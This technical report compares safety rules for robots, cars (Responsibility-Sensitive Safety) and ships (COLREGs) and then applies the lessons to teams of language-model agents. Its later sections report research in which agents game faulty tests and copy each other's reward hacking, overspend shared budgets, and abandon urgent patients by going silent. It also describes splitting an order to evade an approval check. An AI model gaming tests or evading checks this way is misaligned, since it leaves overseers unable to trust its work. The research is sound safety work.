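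All the people in these trials were simulated. In the crowd scenarios, they came from a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians with no robot present. The model could learn how pedestrians respond to each other, but not whether they give a robot more room or stop to look at it. Replaying the recordings would be even less realistic, because replayed people cannot react and would walk into a robot standing in their way.

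### Crowds that move in unfamiliar ways

Prediction errors often lie mainly along one direction, and a circle large enough to cover them wastes space on either side. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) uses ellipses instead, estimating their shape from past errors and adjusting their size with an adaptive rule. If errors reach 0.8 metres along a person's path but only 0.2 metres to the side, the ellipse covers 0.5 square metres and the circle covers 2.

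The ellipses determine a penalty used in training a neural network to steer, and are not part of a barrier constraint. The strength of the penalty depends on the worst 5% of training runs rather than the average. No filter checks the network's commands afterwards.

Li and colleagues tested the network among 20 simulated people in a 12-metre-wide square, with 1,250 runs for each type of crowd. GenSafeNav, the best of the earlier methods they compared, uses adaptive circles.

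| Crowd | Collisions, GenSafeNav | Collisions, ellipses | Time to goal, GenSafeNav | Time to goal, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.7% | 2.2% | 17.5 s | 17.0 s |
| Stream crossing the robot's path | 26.8% | 21.4% | 18.8 s | 17.4 s |
| Two streams merging | 19.9% | 13.3% | 31.7 s | 27.2 s |
| People who speed up | 30.1% | 24.3% | 17.8 s | 17.0 s |

The new method reduced collisions in every unfamiliar crowd, but only part of the improvement comes from the ellipses. When the researchers trained the same network with circles, it collided in 25.5% of the runs with a crossing stream and 25.1% of the runs in which people sped up. The shape therefore mattered for the crossing stream but made almost no difference when people changed speed.

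An unfamiliar crowd affected the collision rate much more than the choice of method did. With ellipses, the rate was 6 to 11 times higher in unfamiliar crowds than in the crowd used for training. In the crossing stream, the ellipses contained the person's position one step ahead only 81% of the time on average, although the target was 90%. The adaptive rule could not fully correct this, partly because the researchers capped the size of the regions to leave the robot room to move. Better predictions would not have prevented every collision, because people in the crossing stream walked at about 1.8 m/s and the robot, with a top speed of 1 m/s, could not always get out of their way.

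Li et al. and Guo et al. also ran their systems on real robots around people. Neither group reports how many encounters or collisions occurred in these tests, so their collision rates apply only to simulated people.

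## Right-of-way rules for cars and ships

Two drivers can cross a junction without exchanging messages or agreeing on how to share the work of avoiding each other, because a public rule determines which of them must give way. Such a rule divides the collision constraint coarsely, assigning most or all of the avoidance to one party based on facts both can see, such as who is behind or who has a stop sign. But a machine also needs numbers for the safe distance and how hard to brake, which traffic law rarely specifies.

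Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed formulas for these numbers. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalizes five rules:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not move recklessly into another car's path.
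3. Wait to be given the right of way instead of taking it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses rules because test driving cannot establish the level of safety its developers want. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the software. A company also cannot promise that its car will never be in a collision, because a car boxed in on a highway cannot stop the others from hitting it. The narrower aim of RSS is that the car should never cause an accident.

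### The safe following distance

The first rule requires a distance from which the rear car can always stop in time. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the distance from the worst case that they consider reasonable:

1. The front car suddenly brakes at its hardest rate, B. It stops after v_f²/(2B) metres.
2. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may meanwhile speed up at a rate of up to a. It covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
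3. The rear car then brakes at b, the rate it guarantees. It stops after another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) metres.

The rear car must stop before it reaches the front car's stopping point, so the safe distance is

d_min = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 43 metres, or just over two seconds at that speed.

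The derivation compares only where the cars stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, stresses that this is enough only if B is larger than b. In that case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. If the rear car has the better brakes, the two can collide while both are still moving. For example, if the rear car brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² without delay, and the front car from 20 m/s at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres, but the rear car gains 12.5 metres on the front car before their speeds are equal.

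### The proper response

As long as the distance is safe, both cars may drive as they like within their normal limits. When it becomes unsafe, RSS requires a "proper response" from each car. The rear car may still accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds, after which it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than B, so the rear car does all the avoiding. The auction method placed no comparable limit on the robot it released.

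When two cars drive toward each other in one lane, both must brake to a stop, and the car going the wrong way must brake harder. With the numbers above, they need 136 metres to stop if both brake equally.

Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car swerves toward another beside it, the sideways distance is the last to become unsafe, so the swerving car must stop moving sideways and the car that keeps to its lane does not need to correct anything.

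At a junction, a car on the minor road must normally be able to stop before it enters the other road. At 10 m/s, with the same settings, it needs 22 metres to stop. While it is further away than that, the car with priority may keep its speed. The minor-road car may also enter if the car with priority has enough room to brake behind it. Priority does not entitle a car to hit someone, so a car with a green light must stop, if it has room, for a car that is stuck in the junction after its own light has turned red.

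A car with several neighbors works out its response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. The responses cannot conflict because they only require a car to reduce its forward or sideways speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that conflicts would arise if a car also had to speed up for a fast car behind it, since it might have to brake for a third car at the same time. The middle robot in the corridor had this problem under equal shares.

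### Blame and the no-collision argument

Under RSS, a car is responsible for a collision if it did not make its proper response. Responsibility here means breaking a rule, not a share of the braking or a willingness to yield. The argument that rule-abiding cars never collide has four steps:

1. Every pair of cars starts in a safe situation, and no pair can collide without first entering a dangerous one.
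2. When a situation becomes dangerous, the proper responses of both cars prevent a collision until it is safe again or the cars stop approaching each other.
3. The next dangerous situation again starts from a safe one, so by induction the pair never collides.
4. Responses to different neighbors do not conflict, so every car can carry out all of them.

If two cars collide in full view of each other, at least one must therefore have broken a rule. This holds if no front car brakes harder than B, every car can respond within ρ seconds and brake at b, and the cars measure each other's motion correctly.

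RSS adds a further rule for drivers who cannot see each other. A driver may assume that hidden road users keep within a speed range set for that place and have responded properly to the traffic around them. Drivers, in turn, must not surprise others who cannot see them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone follows these rules, all drivers behave as if they could see one another. The proof covers only views blocked by another road user, although the paper's first example of an obstruction is a building.

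### What the formal proofs cover

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of this argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved that two cars in one lane do not collide if they follow the rules, whether they drive in the same direction or toward each other. For cars driving in the same direction, the proof shows that the rear car's stopping point never passes the front car's.

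They also proved that the safe distance is the smallest possible. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behavior leads to a collision. (The published formula omits the square of ρ in one term. This is probably a misprint, since for any response time other than one second, either the safety proof or the minimality proof would fail.)

The proofs do not cover sideways motion, so they omit the rule against reckless cutting in. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping. Strauss and Mitsch left that case to future work.

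Their software also generates monitors that raise an alarm when a car departs from the proven model. In one simulation, a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one time step too long. The monitor detected the fault early enough that the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

Hasuo describes the logical structure behind such proofs. Each RSS rule pairs a condition that a car can check now with a response that keeps the car safe when it starts from any state where the condition holds. A valid barrier function works the same way, with h ≥ 0 as the condition. But under RSS, each car relies on the others to follow the rules and must follow them itself, so Hasuo compares the rules to contracts.

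Two papers extend this logic. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents the first formal framework for proving control strategies safe at intersections. In experiments, a condition derived with this framework was safe without being overly conservative. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) added fallbacks and tested the resulting design on a car that has to pull over.

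Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined the wording of the rules instead of the formulas. They translated them into a deontic logic, which is a logic of obligations and permissions, and found several problems:

- If right of way is only ever given and never taken, everyone may wait forever. The rule also needs to require that somebody receive it.
- One natural translation has an absurd consequence. A car sliding helplessly into a junction would be obliged to make everybody else give way.
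- The rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents were too vague to translate. The 2017 paper does define both mathematically, but its definitions contain many more assumptions than the one-line rules.
- A car may contribute to an accident between two others, because RSS considers only pairs that include the car itself. For example, repeated braking may make the car behind brake too, and a third car may then hit that one.

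The last problem is consistent with the no-collision argument, because a third car that had kept its distance would have stopped in time. It still matters in ordinary traffic, where many drivers follow too closely and the first car could have avoided triggering the collision.

### Parameters, hidden cars and blameless crashes

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed numbers. For two cars at 20 m/s, changing one value at a time gives:

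| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 68 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| The rear car guarantees 6 m/s² | 24 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a larger B covers more of the cars on the road but makes traffic slower and more defensive. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human drivers, robotic cars, and wet or icy roads.

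*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic motion, instead infers the acceleration and braking limits of surrounding vehicles from their recorded paths. This is risky for B, because a driver who has so far braked gently can still brake at 8 m/s², and underestimating that limit makes the safe distance too short. Under the pairwise certificate, underestimating a neighbor's braking limit was safe, because that certificate relies on the neighbor's braking to help avoid a collision.

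*VLM-CASE* (2026) rewrites the sideways rule for staying in a lane so that it depends on road friction, because tires that are already braking have less grip left for steering.

*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult traffic scenes for testing, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. Many scenes that violate RSS are still solvable, so it replaces the distances with limits closer to what is physically possible.

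The following-distance rule has the opposite weakness when an obstacle is hidden. Suppose the front car in the example swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. The car behind is 43 metres away, as the rules require, but in the worst case it needs 68 metres to stop at its guaranteed braking rate. It then hits the stationary car at about 14 m/s, though neither of these two cars has broken the following-distance rule. The car that swerved did break a rule but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility is unclear here.

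Their defence is that nobody could drive normally on a highway while allowing for a stationary car in front of every car ahead. At 30 m/s, even a car that can brake at 10 m/s² would need a gap of 45 metres, and drivers commonly keep less. The fifth rule also helps, because it requires the car to swerve or brake harder if it safely can. In the example, braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in time.

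A car that follows RSS can also hurt a pedestrian. Under RSS, the car is not responsible if someone steps onto a crossing against a red light when it is too close to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car may approach such a crossing at normal speed even if someone is waiting there. Many careful drivers would slow down for a child at the kerb. The reply is again that a car could hardly drive at all if it had to prepare for every possible mistake.

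Blame is attractive as a design principle because manufacturers want to know what they are liable for. Hasuo argues that uncertainty about liability is holding back self-driving cars, and that clear rules would remove it. But a car can crash often without ever being to blame, so a regulator would also have to look at the collision rate. The formulas also cannot settle liability by themselves. The 2017 paper presents RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty of care, which it notes that courts clarify over time.

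### RSS in standards and practice

The main standard in this area, IEEE 2846, was published in 2022 and lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of a safety model must consider. Hasuo includes its development among the standardization efforts in which people often advocated RSS, but the standard's published scope does not name RSS or any other model. According to IEEE's working group, the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

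IEEE (2026) reports that a guide to applying the standard came out in April 2025, followed in May 2026 by an amendment covering more scenarios and road users. Eight companies have active votes in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye.

RSS is both a design rule and a measuring tool. Strauss and Mitsch write that Mobileye has based its self-driving car on it. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a motion planner that extends RSS, describes an open-source library that works with the CARLA driving simulator and Baidu's Apollo software. The paper also reports that researchers use RSS to block unsafe actions while a car learns to drive by trial and error.

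*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to cars that run part of their driving software on remote computers. Delay matters for these cars because the safe distance in the formula grows with response time. In the example at 20 m/s, an extra tenth of a second adds nearly 4 metres.

Mobileye has mostly supplied other companies, but Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the company now plans to run its own taxis in one US city.

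### The collision regulations at sea

Ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which date from 1972. For two vessels under power that can see each other, they distinguish three encounters:

| Encounter | Who keeps clear | What the other vessel does |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port to port | The same |
| Crossing | The vessel that has the other on its starboard side, which should also avoid crossing ahead | Keeps its course and speed |
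| Overtaking | The overtaking vessel | Keeps its course and speed |

The head-on rule has both ships turn right, so they pass each other without having to agree on a side. This rule prevents the deadlock that can arise when the pairwise certificate only makes two robots brake.

The regulations also take maneuverability into account. A vessel under power normally keeps clear of a sailing boat, and both keep clear of a ship that cannot steer.

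The give-way vessel must act early, and clearly enough for the other vessel to notice. The other, called the stand-on vessel, holds its course and speed so that its movements are easy to predict. It may act once the give-way vessel is plainly failing to give way, and it must act when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

These duties are hard to turn into code. The regulations require action "in ample time" and "good seamanship" but give no distances or times. A programmer has to choose a threshold for each, and if two ships use different thresholds, their programs may produce different answers about whether the stand-on vessel should still be holding its course. Another rule permits a vessel to depart from the regulations when necessary to avoid immediate danger, so no fixed list of manoeuvres would be complete.

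The regulations also define these encounters only for two vessels, which Paine and colleagues identify as the underlying cause of the problems when several boats meet. A ship with one vessel crossing from starboard and another from port may have to turn for the first while holding its course for the second. RSS avoids such contradictions because it never requires a car to keep going.

In fog, when vessels cannot see each other, the regulations designate no stand-on vessel. Each must travel at a safe speed and avoid the other. RSS instead still applies priority rules to hidden traffic and relies on assumed speed limits.

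### Barrier filters and sea rules on the same boats

Paine and colleagues compared their worst-case barrier filter with a controller that follows the COLREGs, and with a combination of the two. The COLREGs controller scores possible manoeuvres against each nearby boat and chooses the best compromise. The simulated boats started on the edge of a 64-metre circle and crossed to the other side at between 1 and 2 m/s, so a boat could meet up to three others at once. Each method went through 100,000 encounters:

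| Method | Near misses (within 10 m) | Collisions (within 3 m) | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Barrier filter only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The filter eliminated collisions, and adding the sea rules removed most of the detours it caused. The combination also had far fewer near misses than the filter alone. Paine and colleagues explain that the COLREGs controller made boats more likely to slow down and let an encounter resolve itself. The filter then had to intervene only in emergencies, when the regulations require whatever manoeuvre avoids a collision.

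The 34 collisions are weak evidence against the regulations, because the test deliberately creates encounters among several boats that the regulations do not cover. The filter was meant to keep boats 15 metres apart, so each of its 174 near misses broke that limit. Its motion model leaves out inertia, the boats drifted in simulated wind and waves, and the filter loosens a constraint when it finds no safe command.

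In the trials on the water, a human driver broke the rules, a case the table does not cover. The filter alone was enough to avoid collisions, but the largest uncrewed boat made several sharp turns before turning around. Adding the sea rules made the encounters more efficient, as it had in the simulations. Paine and colleagues do not report how close the boats came, so readers cannot estimate the remaining risk from these trials.

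### Fixed rules compared with computed shares

A public rule is easier to predict than a computed share. Anyone can see which car is behind, but an outsider cannot see a robot's γ or its intended velocity, which some methods use to set the shares. Rules can still be ambiguous in borderline cases, for example when one captain judges an encounter to be head-on and the other judges it to be a crossing. The COLREGs therefore set cautious defaults. A captain in doubt must assume that the vessels are meeting head-on, or that their own vessel is overtaking. RSS similarly requires a car that does not know another car's route to allow for every possible route.

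Computed shares let robots follow each other more closely. Under the pairwise certificate, one robot may follow another at 20 m/s with only 5 metres beyond the safety distance, whereas RSS requires 43 metres. The certificate can allow this because the front robot must help if the gap closes too fast, by braking less or speeding up. On a road, the front car may be unable to help because it has to brake for a child. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car follows half a second later at 4 m/s², the extra 5 metres are gone after 1.2 seconds, with the cars closing at 7 m/s.

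Fixed rules can also waste effort by making the less agile vehicle give way. Dividing the avoidance effort according to capability prevents this, but each robot first needs information about the other's capabilities.

Right-of-way rules have an advantage when one party errs. At the boundary of the cooperative certificate, both robots are already braking as hard as they can, so neither can make up for a failure by the other. When a rule makes one car solely responsible for avoiding a collision, the other can still brake if the first fails to. Errors are also easier to see under such rules, because an observer can tell when a car fails to brake before a stop line but not whether a robot is supplying 40% of a constraint.

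The reserve helps only if the party with priority uses it soon enough. Suppose a car on the minor road is 22 metres from the junction at 10 m/s and does not brake. A car with priority is 44 metres away at 20 m/s, so both would arrive after 2.2 seconds. The driver with priority must give the other driver half a second to respond, then needs another half second to react. By then the car with priority is 24 metres from the junction. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it arrives only 0.2 seconds after the other car and probably hits it. At 8 m/s² it arrives 0.8 seconds later, when the other car has moved on 8 metres and may just be clear.

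## What carries over to many interacting AI agents

Software agents built on language models buy, book and write code for different people, often from a shared account or calendar. Like robots under a decentralized certificate, each acts without knowing what the others are about to do. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a four-agent research system in which, in late 2025, two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which such agents overran a budget.

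No published work seems to check whether each premise of the collision theorem holds for AI agents. The experiments and proofs below are published, but the parallels with robots are this report's inferences unless a named work draws them.

### A budget as a safe set

Suppose ten purchasing agents, each working for a different employee, share a budget of $1,000. Let h be the budget minus the money already spent and the most that pending orders could still cost. The team is safe while h ≥ 0. If agent i now places orders that can cost at most p_i, the team stays safe as long as

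p_1 + p_2 + … + p_10 ≤ h.

This is a joint constraint, linear in the agents' commands. If it holds in every round, a budget that starts in the safe set stays in it.

No agent can check a shared constraint alone. If three agents share a budget with $300 left and each orders $200 of goods, each order is within the balance the agent sees, but together they overspend by $300. Two robots make the same mistake when each uses all of a shared allowance for speeding up.

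Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*. Their travel assistant combines an itinerary planner, a budget planner and a packing system, and the first two spend the same money. Each component satisfies its own constraints. When the researchers ran them one after another, the plans broke a shared limit in 20.7% of the budgeted requests that had a workable plan. Language models that used the same systems as tools exceeded the money limit in 15–30% of cases. These failures occurred without a conflict of interest, since all the components served one traveler.

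### An unsafe state that everyone can measure

Dollars are easy to count, but an employer also wants purchasing agents not to pay bribes or leak customer data, and neither requirement has an obvious h. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) addresses this problem for a single agent. An engineer describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write to a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for a change, and the filter uses only these facts. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the agent's logs showed that the remaining facts were inadequate. They stress that such a test can show that a list of facts is inadequate but can never prove that it is adequate.

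People can also agree on measurable limits that cannot all be met at once. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built such a conflict into an experiment in *Aligning AI Teams*. Agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. A safety filter with both limits as constraints would have no allowed command. The researchers wanted to see which limit the agents would choose to break.

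### What an action will do

A double integrator that brakes at 1 m/s² for one second loses exactly 1 m/s, but an AI agent often learns how much of its budget an action uses only afterwards. Ye and Tan point out that a language model's token use is known only when a call has finished, so a monitor can prevent the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. In one of their trials, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The excess was 16% of the team's total allowance, slightly more than the 10–15% reserve they describe as typical.

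A designer can plan with estimated costs instead. Dev and colleagues required each trip to stay within budget with 90% probability, and tested every plan on fresh simulated prices before releasing it. None of the released plans failed an independent simulation with the same price model, but when prices varied 25% more than the model assumed, only 0.7% still counted as within the limit. A safety filter fails in the same way if it assumes robots can brake harder than they can.

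Other agents make effects still harder to predict. Baheri and Wei's proof assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it, and they exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity. This assumption holds for a file system but not for a supplier's sales agent that remembers how much a particular buyer paid last time.

Agents can also act on old information, as Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found in *Worse Together*. In one of their settings, personal assistants for 4 to 16 people handled a shared food order or travel booking, and one person had a specific request. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that completed the task had been sent the request. But the request was in that agent's context by the time it completed the task in only 47–67% of those runs.

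The researchers reran failed runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, the request was honored in 73% of the reruns with Claude Opus 5 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 5. When they repeated the runs without the rule, the rates were 46% and 30%.

### Shares that cover the whole duty

Money is easy to divide. Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent gives its subordinates add up to no more than its own. This splits a spending limit among agents, much as b_i + b_j = b_ij splits the responsibility for braking between two robots. If the three purchasing agents get $100 each, they cannot overspend the remaining $300, even without exchanging messages.

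*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that agents that cannot communicate can safely spend only money reserved for each of them alone. Suppose two agents lose their connection while both are allowed to spend the last $50. Neither can tell whether the other has already spent it, so an agent that spends it risks exceeding the shared budget.

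Fixed shares have a drawback here too. Dev and colleagues reserved a fixed share of the travel budget for attractions. When the budget was at most 10% above the lowest workable amount, increasing that share from 5% to 30% increased the proportion of requests with plans over a limit from 1% to 43%.

Some duties, such as making sure the finished product is safe, are not measured in dollars. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the sepsis task either to one agent or to a team of nine. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight modules for eight coders, who each wrote one and could not message one another. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times for each of five Claude models.

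The teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's when both used Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. The second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will do on another.

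The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, notice that it endangered patients, or try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviors in a regression removed 84% of the gap.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers did not assign the behaviors at random, and the language model used to find them in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

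Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not reliably close the gap, nor did code reviews or a group chat. A coder can accept responsibility for the whole system and still leave the testing to the other seven, whereas two robots that each take on all the braking will both brake. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any module, worked for three of the five models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have both a safety lead and a written safety specification from the project manager.

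These teams had a common goal. Paliskara and colleagues tested agents with different users, in a setting close to the shared purchasing budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, and all the jobs drew on one allowance of tokens. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the allowance was 100 million. The researchers scored the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible:

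| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

As teams that could exchange messages grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the score at every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent that served everyone. The teams had apparently lacked someone to set priorities. Because the score measures useful work rather than overspending, these teams resemble deadlocked robots more than colliding ones.

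Identical agents with identical information also have trouble dividing work, much as two robots do when they reach a doorway together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that putting a different number in each agent's prompt helps. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests to complete eight jobs. With one of the models, they completed an average of 7.3 jobs when each prompt contained a different number, 6.0 when the prompts contained no number and 5.1 when all nine contained the same number.

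### When breaking the rules is contagious

A robot that ignores its share of a constraint endangers its neighbors, but the neighbors' safety filters keep working. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, however, Vaid (2026) found that AI agents can pick up rule-breaking from one another.

In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the test, and to abort and explain if the task was impossible. Some agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected" in most experiments.

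When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. Models differed widely. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After acceptance, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

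Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Four-fifths of the agents used the same model, and all the tasks were programming problems.

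Contagion affects how large a safety margin must be. Suppose the ten purchasing agents get $80 each, which leaves a reserve of $200, and an agent that ignores its limit overspends by $100. The reserve covers two such agents. If each agent ignores its limit independently with a probability of 7%, the reserve is too small about 3% of the time. If nearly all the others follow once one has got away with it, the reserve is too small whenever any agent starts, which happens about 52% of the time. The rates come from Vaid's programming task and serve only as an illustration, but the calculation shows that the usual assumption of independent failures can lead to a large underestimate of the risk.

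A payment service that declines orders above an agent's share of a budget doesn't rely on the agent to comply, just as the Robotarium's filter doesn't rely on its visitors' programs to avoid collisions. But the service can enforce limits only on what it measures. If purchases above $500 need approval, an agent can avoid the check by splitting a $900 order into two $450 orders. If the service accepts both, every other agent could learn from a shared purchase record that splitting orders works.

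### A safe way to stop

An agent that buys nothing satisfies every spending limit, just as robots that can stop instantly satisfy every constraint by standing still. Baheri and Wei explicitly assume that their agent can halt and hand over to a person from any state that is not already unsafe. They tested one filter with seven controllers, six of them based on language models. The worst controller did harm in 84.7% of its runs without the filter, but no controller did harm in a total of 1,050 runs with it. They note that a filter that permits only halting would be just as safe, so they also look for one that forbids as little as possible.

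Stopping an agent does not stop its orders. Zhu and Wang give an example with two workers, A and B, that may make one payment each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the pool.
4. B spends that allowance too.
5. A's original payment goes through, so the team has made three payments instead of two.

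The remedy is to keep the full amount reserved until the outcome is certain, which is why h subtracts pending orders. Leaving them out is the same kind of mistake as using h = d for the robot and the wall, because both ignore what is already under way. Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps spending within the budget if every payment passes through a trusted gateway. They tested it with model checking and simulated crashes, not with live AI agents.

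Agents can also cause harm by doing nothing. In another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents at a fully booked clinic had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients. Some agents based on GPT-5.6-terra gave five empty replies in a row, after which the software retired them. Calls from at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients then went unanswered, and none of the 63 got an appointment in time. Other agents gave up more politely, offering a waiting list or self-care advice. Instructions that ruled out these alternatives and added two other rules raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent handling all the calls achieved 84.3%.

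Vaid's agents could harmlessly abort and report the test, but many cheated instead. A safe stop protects a team only if agents choose it when they cannot succeed, or if something outside them forces them to stop.

### Logic and physics

Some of the robot results do not depend on physics. Individually safe actions can be jointly unsafe because their effects add up, whether the actions spend dollars or set accelerations. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a version of this for capabilities, in which two agents together reach a forbidden goal that neither could reach alone. For example, if one purchasing agent can register suppliers and another can approve payments, together they can pay a supplier that does not exist. The proof shows that a graph linking capabilities only in pairs misses such cases, much as the pairwise margins missed the conflict among three robots in a corridor.

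The other two lessons are weaker than they sound, because losing a guarantee does not always lead to harm. If the agents' shares of a duty add up to less than the whole, the guarantee fails, but whether any agent covers the rest has to be tested. The single agents in the sepsis experiment checked the whole program more often without any special instruction. Similarly, a proof that assumes full compliance no longer holds if one agent defects, but the others may have room to compensate.

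Much of what makes the certificates practical does depend on physics:

| Robots | Purchasing agents |
|---|---|
| Only nearby robots can collide, so each can ignore those beyond a known radius. | Any agent with access to the account can empty it. |
| Acceleration has a limit, so a neighbor's worst next move is computable. | One order can cost any amount unless the payment service caps it. |
| A gap shrinks gradually, so a robot can respond as it closes. | A balance can go from ample to negative in a single order. |
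| Momentum forces robots to brake early. | Refusing an order takes effect at once, though pending orders still count. |

In the last row, the purchasing agents have the easier case. A budget can only require an agent to spend less, so limits from different sources cannot require opposite actions, unlike the constraints that neighbors placed on the middle robot in the corridor. Conflicts can arise again when an agent also has a duty to act, such as paying an insurance premium by Friday.

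### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for the comparison is that researchers already put filters around language models. Baheri and Wei treat the model as an unknown controller, and their certificate stays valid when a newer model replaces it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trains a guardrail that steers an agent back to safety instead of only refusing. *BarrierSteer* applies control barrier functions to a language model's internal states as it generates text. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier filters as the core mechanism for correcting a language model's commands before a machine carries them out.

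These methods all filter a model's output, and none divides a constraint among a team. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) has the nearest published counterpart to responsibility shares. When an agent makes several tool calls in parallel, each branch specifies which changes by the other branches it can tolerate and what it guarantees to them. So far this part is a specification without a machine-checked proof.

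Baheri and Wei also give an argument against applying barrier filters directly to AI agents. These filters start from a model of how the system moves, and an agent that works through tool calls has no such model. Baheri and Wei instead estimate the effects of the agent's actions from logs.

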